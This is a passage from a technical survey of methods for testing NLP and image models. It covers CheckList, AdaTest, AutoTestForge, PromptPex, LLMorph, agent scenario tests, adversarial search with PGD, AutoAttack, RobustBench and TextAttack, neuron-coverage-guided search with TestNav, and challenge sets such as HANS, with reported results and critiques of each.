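| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
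| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

These systems are long out of date. The table also does not show how often the services failed overall, because the researchers chose to publish tests with high fail rates. It does still show that a model can score well on a benchmark and fail targeted tests. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews containing a negation, but failed most cases in the last row. Real reviews often contain other words that reveal the sentiment, and the template removes them.

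Templates also allow controlled comparisons that real text rarely provides. A BERT question-answering model was given sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time, but when the man's and woman's names were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

Two user studies examined whether other people could find bugs this way. In the first, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours with CheckList. They thought of roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs, although they had already tested the service extensively.

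In the second study, 18 people had two hours to test a BERT model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. They worked in three groups of six, and the table shows the average per person.

| | No guidance | List of abilities | Abilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

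Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of abilities. Templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40, but the number of serious bugs found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups this small. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they had found, but a new user's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

### AdaTest: a model proposes and a person selects

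CheckList still depends on the tester's imagination. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave the inventive part to a language model, GPT-3, and kept a person to judge the results. Their tool, AdaTest, starts from a topic and a handful of tests, each of which pairs a sentence with an expectation such as "not negative". It then repeats four steps:

1. The program copies about seven of the topic's tests into a prompt, usually placing those that the target model handles worst near the end, where they influence GPT-3 most.
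2. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 more tests in the same vein.
3. The program runs them on the target model and sorts them by how badly it does, for example by the probability it gives to the wrong label.
4. The person reads the top few and accepts the valid ones, which go into the next prompt.

Repeating the loop moves the tests towards sentences that the model gets wrong. One participant accepted a series that began with "This is not good", which the classifier gave a 0% probability of being positive. The probability rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, a few steps later, to 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". A person has to check the tests because GPT-3 often gets the expected result wrong. For example, it proposed a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative.

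In a study with ten machine-learning practitioners, AdaTest users found about five times as many failures per minute as CheckList users. The practitioners tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, which suggested the next word of a text. Ribeiro and Lundberg did not count invalid tests or near-duplicates.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background to look for harmless political comments that a moderation model called toxic. The participants found ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with a tool that only displayed the model's prediction while they typed. They always used the simpler tool first, so practice probably accounts for some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it explains a factor of 2.5 at most.

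### AutoTestForge: a model writes the templates

AdaTest needs a person in every round. A method from the bank Wells Fargo uses a language model to write tests from real text, so no person has to write them. In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) sorted Amazon reviews into five clusters by topic, picked ten varied, representative reviews from each, and had Llama 2 turn them into short minimum functionality tests. This keeps the tests close to what customers write about, while tests from a template about airline food may not be.

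AutoTestForge automates CheckList by generating a finished test suite from a description of the task, such as sentiment analysis. A language model first describes a sentence structure, then writes templates for it with word lists and a label. The model is prompted to score each template for fluency and return only those scoring at least 9.5 out of 10. CheckList's software fills in the templates, and RoBERTa replaces some words to add variety.

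The labels could be wrong at this point, so five existing classifiers vote on each case:

| Classifiers that agree with the label | What the program does |
|---|---|
| All five | Discards the case as too easy |
| Three or four | Keeps it |
| Two or fewer | Has GPT-3.5 rewrite it, then keeps it |

The program then makes variants of the remaining cases by swapping in related words, inserting details such as a person's religion or nationality, adding typos, and running attack algorithms that look for damaging edits. The five classifiers vote again, and the program drops every case that all five get right.

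Xing and colleagues ran the resulting tests on four small sentiment classifiers. The average fail rate was 30.9%, compared with 16.0% on CheckList's tests and 17.8% on tests from TestAug, an earlier tool based on GPT-3. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the rates were 34.6%, 17.8% and 15.9%, respectively.

Much of this gain probably comes from the filter. Suppose a classifier fails 100 of 1,000 cases, and the program discards 600 that every voter gets right. If the classifier is itself a voter, all 100 of its failures remain, and its fail rate rises from 10% to 25% even though it fails no new cases. This applies to the experiment because two of the four classifiers tested on each task were also among the five voters. The attack algorithms raise the fail rate further. The last vote also doesn't remove cases with wrong labels, since a case stays in the suite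 even if all five classifiers predict a different label.

Templates are easier to compare before the program makes variants of them. The four sentiment classifiers failed 12% of cases from templates written entirely by Claude 3 Opus, 15% from those by GPT-4 and 28% from those by Llama 3 70B. They failed 16% of CheckList's human-written tests. Which writer was used mattered more than whether that writer was human, although wrong labels could account for part of Llama's high figure.

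### PromptPex: tests from the rules in a prompt

Many companies now build a classifier by writing a prompt for a general language model. The prompt usually describes what a valid answer looks like. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses this description to derive tests from the prompt alone.

One of their examples is a prompt that asks for the part of speech of a word in a sentence. It tells the model to return only a tag from a given list, "Unknown" if no tag fits, or "CantAnswer" if the model cannot tag the word. PromptPex processes such a prompt in five steps, using GPT-5 for the first four:

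1. It extracts a description of valid inputs. Here, an input is a sentence and a single word from it.
2. It extracts rules for the output, such as "return only the tag, with no extra text".
3. It writes the opposite of each rule, such as "return the tag together with its full name".
4. It writes valid inputs for each rule and each opposite. One of the resulting tests is "The researchers documented carefully; carefully".
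5. It runs the tests on the models under consideration, and an LLM judge, o4-mini, decides whether each output obeys the prompt.

The opposites help find inputs that could make a model break the rule. One led to a test using the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model may return two tags.

The judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input. It can therefore fail an answer that adds "Output:" before the tag, but it would pass a noun tag for "carefully", because that tag is on the list. PromptPex tests whether an answer follows the instructions. A person must check whether it is correct, and can add the right answers to the saved tests.

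On 22 prompts and four open models, PromptPex's tests led to more rule-breaking outputs than tests that GPT-5 wrote from a single detailed request. The advantage was greatest with gpt-oss, the strongest of the four models. Tests based on the opposites of the extracted rules caught more violations than tests based on the rules themselves. On average, a judge found 89% of the extracted rules in the original prompt. GPT-5 had added the others to fill gaps, for example when a prompt for sorting news articles did not specify what to do with an article that fitted two categories. A developer can use such a rule to improve the prompt, but an output that breaks it does not violate any instruction in the original prompt.

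Sharma and colleagues ran each test only once, with settings that let answers vary, so some of the differences between models on single prompts may be due to chance.

### LLMorph: a catalogue of relations

Cho and colleagues built LLMorph to run 36 of the 191 relations they catalogued. The user supplies unlabelled text, chooses a task and some relations, and gets back a list of the pairs that failed. LLMorph uses ordinary code for 15 of the relations, such as adding spaces or a random sentence, and uses a language model to edit the text for the other 21, including paraphrasing.

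*LLMORPH* works through a question-answering case with GPT-4o. The relation is that random extra spaces should not change the answer:

1. The source input is a statement, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and a question asking which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the statement and to answer "unknown" if it cannot tell.
2. LLMorph adds spaces to make the follow-up input.
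3. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.
4. A small model turns both answers into vectors and measures their similarity. A score of at least 0.8 would count as the same answer. This pair does not reach it, so the test fails.

"Unknown" is the right answer here. Glaciers do carve cirques in reality, but the statement says only that they form there.

Cho and colleagues measured fail rates of 12% for question answering, 17% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 25% for sentiment analysis and 32% for naming the relation between two people or things. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 3.1 18% and Hermes 2 21%.

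The share of false alarms was about 40% overall and ranged from zero to 70% depending on the relation and task. Bad edits were the most common cause. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Other false alarms came from how the test compared answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with an equivalent answer. When a model had to state how Charles I and Charles II were related, "son" and "successor" were both correct, but the test treated them as a contradiction.

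Rerunning failed tests helps with only some of these errors. Cho and colleagues repeated about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times, and only 28% failed every time. Most false alarms caused by the comparison of answers disappeared in at least one run. But 46% of those caused by bad edits recurred in all ten, because the edited text was just as unreadable each time.

### Scenarios for agents

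LLMorph and PromptPex both treat a model as taking one input and returning one answer. An agent may exchange several messages with a user and act between them, for example by searching a database or sending a payment. To test an agent with Giskard's third version, the tester writes a scenario, a series of turns with the agent, along with checks on the results.

Take a shop's support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. In the first turn, a customer asks for a refund for a lamp. In the second, the customer adds that it was the smaller of two lamps. The agent's last message might be "Your refund is on its way", which looks correct but does not reveal whether the agent refunded the right lamp or issued a refund at all. The checks therefore have to cover the actions as well as the text:

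- The agent looked up the order before paying.
- It issued exactly one refund.
- The amount was the price of the smaller lamp.

A test case for an agent thus consists of a starting situation (here, the orders in the database), the user's turns, and rules about the agent's actions and their effects. Comparing the whole sequence of actions with a reference sequence would be too strict, since looking up an order twice does no harm. The same applies to invariance tests. If the customer misspells "refund", the agent may reach the same result through different actions, so the test should usually compare the final state of the orders and payments.

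A customer's scripted second line may no longer make sense if the agent replies to the first message with an unexpected question. A language model can play the customer instead and respond to what the agent writes, but then two runs of the same scenario can diverge for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Generated cases compared with human-written ones

Language models write test cases much faster than people do. Xing and colleagues cite an estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two abilities, and up to two working days for a full set, while a language model takes minutes. But someone still has to check the output. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, a tester who reads 100 reported failures will read 40 that are not real. In AdaTest, a person rejects bad cases as the suite grows, which takes time earlier but makes the suite easier to reuse.

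Generated cases also tend to be more varied than templates. CheckList's published tests had produced fail rates of only 4% and zero for Microsoft's service on two of the topics in the AdaTest study. AdaTest users found many failures on those topics, some of which depended on tiny differences in wording. For example, the service labeled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. When one bilingual user looked for gender errors in translations, the sentences the user wrote without AdaTest combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, nearly all about relatives and their jobs. The bugs found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

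Variety also matters when tests are used to repair a model. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a duplicate-question model on failed tests and measured its accuracy on a separate, difficult set of question pairs. Training on CheckList's templates lowered accuracy from 44% to 33%, probably because the model learned shortcuts from the repeated wording. Training on AdaTest's cases, which they collected over several rounds of testing and retraining, raised accuracy from 44% to 54%.

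Generated test cases are more likely to have wrong labels than cases written by people. A person who writes "I didn't love the food" knows that it is negative, but a program that edits a sentence keeps the original label, which may no longer be correct. For example, one of AutoTestForge's word swaps can turn "delicious" into "acceptable", which makes a positive sentence lukewarm. Tests written by people contain errors too. A table of examples in the CheckList paper labels "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." as negative, though this may be a misprint.

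A model may also write only the kinds of sentences that models handle well. Xing and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. On sentiment analysis, test suites built from human-written templates had an average fail rate of 35%, compared with 20% for suites built from model-written ones. The researchers suggest that this is because model-written sentences are closer to language models' training data. The second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, does not support this explanation, because the average fail rates across the four models were 34% for human-written templates and 38% for model-written ones. The evidence for such blind spots is therefore mixed. LLMorph risks this problem by default, because the model under test writes its own paraphrases unless the user chooses another model.

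People also have blind spots. In the moderation study, some participants wrote comments on behalf of people with the opposite politics. Reviewers who held those politics were only half as likely to say they might post these comments as they were for comments written by people who shared their views.

Cases that a tool has adapted to one model may be too easy for another. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed tests about immigration against Microsoft's service and then ran them on Google's, which passed them all. After one more round of suggestions, aimed at Google's service, they found that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

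## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

AdaTest's users guide the search for a model's errors by reading a few candidate tests in every round. A program can guide the search itself if the tester first decides which edits it may make to an input. The program tries an edit, checks its effect on the model's output and uses the result to choose the next edit. It stops when the model's answer changes or the attempts run out. Researchers call such a search an attack and the failing input an adversarial example, even when the model's own developer runs the search.

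### Average case and worst case over the same edits

Take an input x with the correct answer y, and let S(x) be the set of edited versions that the tester allows, such as every version with one typo. For a model f, the contrast between typical and worst-case behaviour then becomes two scores over the same edits:

average-case accuracy = average over x of [share of x′ in S(x) with f(x′) = y]

worst-case accuracy = share of x for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

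The short review with four damaging typos out of 80 counts as 0.95 in the average case and as zero in the worst case.

Random sampling is enough to estimate a model's average performance, and extra samples only make the estimate more precise. But extra samples tend to make the measured worst-case performance lower, because each one is another chance to find a failure. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the edited versions of every input. It passes 99% of the tests with one random version per input, but with 100 versions per input, the same model gets all of them right for only about 37% of inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰). A worst-case figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of versions tried per input.

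Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, used a toolkit called RobTest to measure average-case and worst-case accuracy on the same typos. They took 1,000 sentences from film reviews and made at least 100 misspelt versions of each at every strength. They tested a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, which got 95.3% of the clean sentences right. At the lightest strength, its average-case accuracy was 90.1%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of sentences for which it got every version right, was only 35.5%. At the heaviest strength, the average was 54.4% and the worst case 0.1%. Worst-case scores this close to zero cannot be used to tell a better model from a worse one, so the average is still useful even to someone worried about attackers.

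### Projected gradient descent

For image classifiers, the search is usually limited to images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a fixed amount, ε (epsilon). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard ε is 8/255. This means that each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, can each change by up to 8, which a person hardly notices.

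A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values. Each has up to 17 settings, from −8 to +8, so the set can contain 17³⁰⁷² images, which is too many to test them all. An efficient exact method is also unlikely, because *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact worst case for sets of this type is NP-hard even for a single-layer network.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the inside of the model to find a promising direction. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct class. The common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss describes how the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all 3,072 values at once. The search then goes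 as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random image in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step η (eta), up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, back to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the classifier's label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

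As a formula, with P for the projection and L for the loss, each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Take a pixel value of 120, with ε at 8 and η at 3. If raising the value keeps raising the loss, it goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. (The method keeps the name "descent" from its usual job of lowering a loss, though here it climbs.)

PGD can fail to find an adversarial input even when the model is not robust. One cause is a poorly chosen step size, since this setting strongly affects the result. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually levels off after a few rounds, so running PGD for longer does not make up for a bad step size.

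The search can also fail because of the loss it uses. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a milder form of this problem in a published model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An improved PGD reduced the model's accuracy only to 79.7% when it used cross-entropy, but to 41.2% when it used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

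### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and leaves the tester nothing to adjust:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and restarts from the best image so far.
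- **APGD with a scale-free loss** runs the same search towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that carries the image over the boundary into a wrong class, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the model's output scores, never its gradients, and gets 5,000 queries per image.

The scale-free loss is called the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it is

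−(score of the correct class − best other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 5, 4 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 leaves this loss unchanged, whereas it can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

AutoAttack needs no tuning because APGD adjusts its own step size, and Croce and Hein kept every other setting the same for all datasets and models. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so each attack can make up for the weaknesses of the others. Three of the attacks were far weaker than the best of the four on at least one model each: cross-entropy APGD left accuracy 89 points higher, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. The fourth, APGD with a scale-free loss, was never more than 12 points behind the best.

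### The RobustBench ranking

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to classifiers that researchers have hardened against attack, mostly through adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the model the correct labels for the resulting images. The share of test images that a model still gets right is its robust accuracy. Where some other attack has pushed a model lower than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard also lists that figure and ranks by it. (A separate leaderboard covers fog, blur and similar corruptions, scored as a plain average.)

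On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, the top model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It therefore classifies about 20% of the images correctly only until they are changed in a nearly invisible way. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

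The newest entries on this leaderboard date from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The paper mainly examines how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images, which the leaderboard does not show because it lists hardly any ordinary models for comparison. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right, about six points more than the leading robust model. Part of that difference comes from network design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Across 96 models on the leaderboard, the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images.

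A perfect robust score may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the leading model, tested people on the attacked images that the model got wrong, and they got many of them wrong too. A change of 8 per pixel value can evidently alter what a small photograph depicts, so some of the missing 26 points are due to flaws in the test.

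### Searching text with TextAttack

Text allows no small steps. No word lies a fraction of the way from "good" to "fine", so a program has to try out whole replacements. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper behind the library of that name, breaks every attack of this type into four parts, which a user can swap independently:

| Part | What it does | Some of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides whether the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label; one particular wrong label; a translation below a set quality score |
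| Constraints | Reject edits that stray too far from the original | Same part of speech; similar word vectors; a grammar checker |
| Transformation | Proposes edits | Synonyms; typos |
| Search method | Chooses which edits to try and keep | Greedy search; beam search; genetic algorithm |

The transformation and the constraints together define the allowed set S(x), and the search method looks for a member that meets the goal.

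In an invented example, a sentiment classifier correctly labels the sentence "A slow but charming film" positive. The goal is to make it output any other label, the transformation replaces words with synonyms, and the constraint is that the part of speech must not change. The greedy search ranks the words by importance, then works down the ranking and keeps the best replacement for each.

| Queries | What the program submits | Probability of "positive" |
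|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original sentence | 92% |
| 2–6 | The sentence with one word hidden: "A", "slow", "but", "charming", "film" | 92%, 97%, 88%, 35%, 90% |
| 7–9 | "charming" replaced by "delightful", "pleasant", "quaint" | 95%, 81%, 58% |
| 10–12 | "quaint" kept, and "film" replaced by "movie", "picture", "flick" | 57%, 52%, 44% |

Hiding "charming" lowers the probability most, so the program starts there. The synonym list includes "charm", but the constraint rejects it before the model is queried. "Quaint" lowers the probability more than the other synonyms, so the program keeps it. Next in the ranking are "but", which has no synonyms on the list, and then "film". The model classifies the twelfth query, "A slow but quaint flick", as negative, and the search ends. As this run shows, the search can change a sentence's meaning, because it picks the synonym that lowers the score most, and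 that is often the one furthest from the original meaning.

Greedy search needs at most 1 + 20 + 200 = 221 queries for a sentence of 20 words with ten possible replacements each, while the full set has 11²⁰ members, or about 7 × 10²⁰. If the tester has access to the model's gradients, a gradient calculation can rank the words, which removes the need for the 20 queries with hidden words. The attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) ranks words this way. It stops after 200 queries when it produces training examples and after 2,000 when it evaluates a finished model, so it may well succeed in evaluation on a sentence where the smaller limit would have stopped it.

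Greedy search looks at one word at a time, so it can miss two changes that work only together. It can also find failures for fewer sentences than random changes do. In RobTest, Chen and colleagues also ran a search that hid words to rank their importance, then put typos only in the important ones. At the lightest strength, these typos were much more harmful on average, lowering accuracy to 71.7%, while random typos lowered it to 90.1%. But the search found no failure for 66.3% of the sentences, compared with 35.5% for random typos. Chen and colleagues think the ranking kept the search away from words where a typo would have caused a failure.

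### Neuron coverage and TestNav

A search need not aim at wrong answers directly. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because a test cannot expose a bug in a line that never runs. DeepXplore, a 2017 tool by Pei and colleagues, carried the idea over to neural networks. A network consists of many small computing units, or neurons, and a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

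neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons

DeepXplore generates inputs that activate a larger share of neurons and make several models for the same task disagree. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, since two models that give different labels to the same input cannot both be right.

The comparison with code is loose, though. Running a line of code with the right input can reveal a bug in the specific job it does, whereas a neuron contributes to many predictions, and its activation doesn't show whether the final label is correct. Later researchers refined the measure, for example by dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting how many the tests reach, but these versions still measure activity instead of errors.

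*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tries several of these measures as guides for a search. Its tool, TestNav, looks for harmful combinations of edits, such as slight blur with strong noise. Four types of edit at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Trying all of them on 10,000 images takes about 13 million predictions. Brittlebench, a benchmark for language models, also combines perturbations, applying them in pairs.

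TestNav scores each combination on how far the model's performance drops and how closely the edited inputs resemble the originals. It looks for the combinations that no other beats on both measures, known as the Pareto front. Suppose combination A lowers performance by 10 points at a similarity of 0.9, B by 8 points at 0.8, and C by 30 points at 0.5. TestNav discards B because A beats it on both measures, and keeps A and C because neither beats the other on both.

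The search uses an existing evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II. It scores 110 random combinations, then mixes and slightly alters them to produce new ones. It scores those too, and keeps the best 110 of the old and new together. When it has to choose between equally good combinations, it picks those with fewer close neighbours on the two scales, to keep the set varied.

Arif and colleagues compared TestNav with three simpler methods. One tried the combinations in random order. The other two, a greedy search and a standard genetic algorithm, used only the lower of each combination's two scores. The models were an image classifier, a RoBERTa model that detects duplicate questions, and a small code-writing model from 2022, which they tested on two sets of programming problems. In each case they ran all 1,296 combinations to find the true front, which had between 12 and 30 members. The scores below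 measure how early each method finds those members, where 1 is best and random order gets about 0.5. Each task appears twice because they used two measures of similarity.

| Task and similarity measure | TestNav | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Duplicate questions, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
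| Duplicate questions, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP code, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP code, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TestNav beat random order in all eight rows but came first in only three. It found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than other methods that also found it, after trying between 36% and 89% of the combinations. At the upper end of that range, running every combination would take little more work. The comparison also favours TestNav somewhat, because Arif and colleagues chose its settings from 64 candidates using results on these same tasks, then gave the genetic algorithm the settings that suited TestNav.

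For images with the SSIM measure, 18 of the 27 members of the front combined two or more types of edit, so a test that applied one corruption at a time would have missed them. Searching only for the largest drop scored 0.185 to 0.384, well below random order, because it led to images so damaged that failure was unsurprising. Searching only for similarity scored 0.612 to 0.771. The top of that range is higher than any TestNav score, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that a search needs both scales.

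The coverage measures had mixed results on the image task. By the SSIM measure, TestNav found 99.3% of the front, compared with 90.0% for a search guided by sections of neuron output and 49.6% for one guided by which neurons were most active in their layer. By the KID measure, the search guided by sections did as well as TestNav. This counts against coverage as a general guide, since its value depended heavily on the version of coverage and the measure of similarity. However, this was a single experiment on one network, and it tested how well coverage picks out combinations of edits, which DeepXplore's coverage measure was not designed to do.

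### Why a failed search proves little

One adversarial example proves that a model can fail, provided the edit to the input was fair. If a search finds none, adversarial examples may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower the measured figure.

The limit has often been far too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output does not vary at random. For 48 of them, robust accuracy came out lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had restarted their own attack 180 times. Four of the CIFAR-10 models give an idea of the range:

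| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |

Going by the original papers, interpolation training and k-winners-take-all were improvements on the 2018 method. Under the same attack, both were worse.

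Even 18.5% overstated the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all, a network design that passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes gradients a poor guide for attacks. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had done much better against it than the other three attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one run, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then made AutoAttack show a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. RobustBench also excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying, because these features tend to defeat the standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

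Defences that meet these rules can still appear more robust than they are. Several entries on RobustBench add a component to an existing robust model. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in the model's internal signals. The last column gives results against attacks adapted to the added component, or against images that fooled the original model.

| Addition | Original model | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, stronger attack |
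|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the extended model scored higher than its base model under AutoAttack but slightly lower under the stronger attack. The additions seem to have made it harder to search for inputs that fool the models, without making the models more robust. Someone who ranked models by AutoAttack alone would put MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, as Bunzel does.

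AutoAttack nevertheless remains in standard use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it and repeats the established advice for testing a defence, which is to design attacks specifically for that defence, use several different kinds, and check that each has run long enough to stop improving.

Mathematical proof can supply the missing lower limit on robust accuracy. For some networks, a program can prove that no change within ε alters the label the network gives to a particular image. One model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Such proofs are hard to obtain for larger images and networks, and they usually give limits far below the true value unless the developer trained the model with verification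 in mind. A CIFAR-10 model trained that way has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

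## Building and curating test datasets

A search can find only the failures that its allowed edits produce. Swapping synonyms won't turn a sincere review into a sarcastic one like "Great, another charger that lasts a week", and substituting neighbouring keys won't reproduce a phone's correction of "definately" to "defiantly". Teams therefore supplement generated cases with collected datasets of people's real mistakes, situations too rare to turn up in a random sample, and inputs that have already caused failures. Someone has to find or write each item and decide on the right answer, so collected sets are usually much smaller than generated ones. How their makers choose the items also has a large effect on the scores.

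### Challenge sets: testing for a suspected shortcut

A challenge set contains items on which a model will fail if it relies on a particular shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one called HANS for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Many models learned this task from MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs with hypotheses written by crowd workers. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the premise implies the hypothesis in 2,158 and does not in only 261. A model could therefore do well on such pairs by comparing words and ignoring their order.

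HANS tests this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. In each example below, the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut: answer "yes" if the hypothesis is… | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
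| a complete clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that a model can't infer the answer from how plausible a sentence is. For example, it is plausible for either a doctor or an actor to pay the other.

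"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) tested whether four models relied on a shortcut, which was to assume that a hypothesis follows from a premise if the premise contains all its words. The models got nearly every pair right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on simple swaps such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right and linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so difficulty alone cannot explain why the models failed mainly when it did not.

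An overall score on HANS hides this pattern because the shortcut gives the right answer on half the pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a tool for discovering shortcuts, trained BERT on MNLI in the usual way and measured 52% on HANS overall, but 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. Training to discourage the shortcuts the tool had found raised the 9.5% to an average of 54%, though the result varied widely over three training runs.

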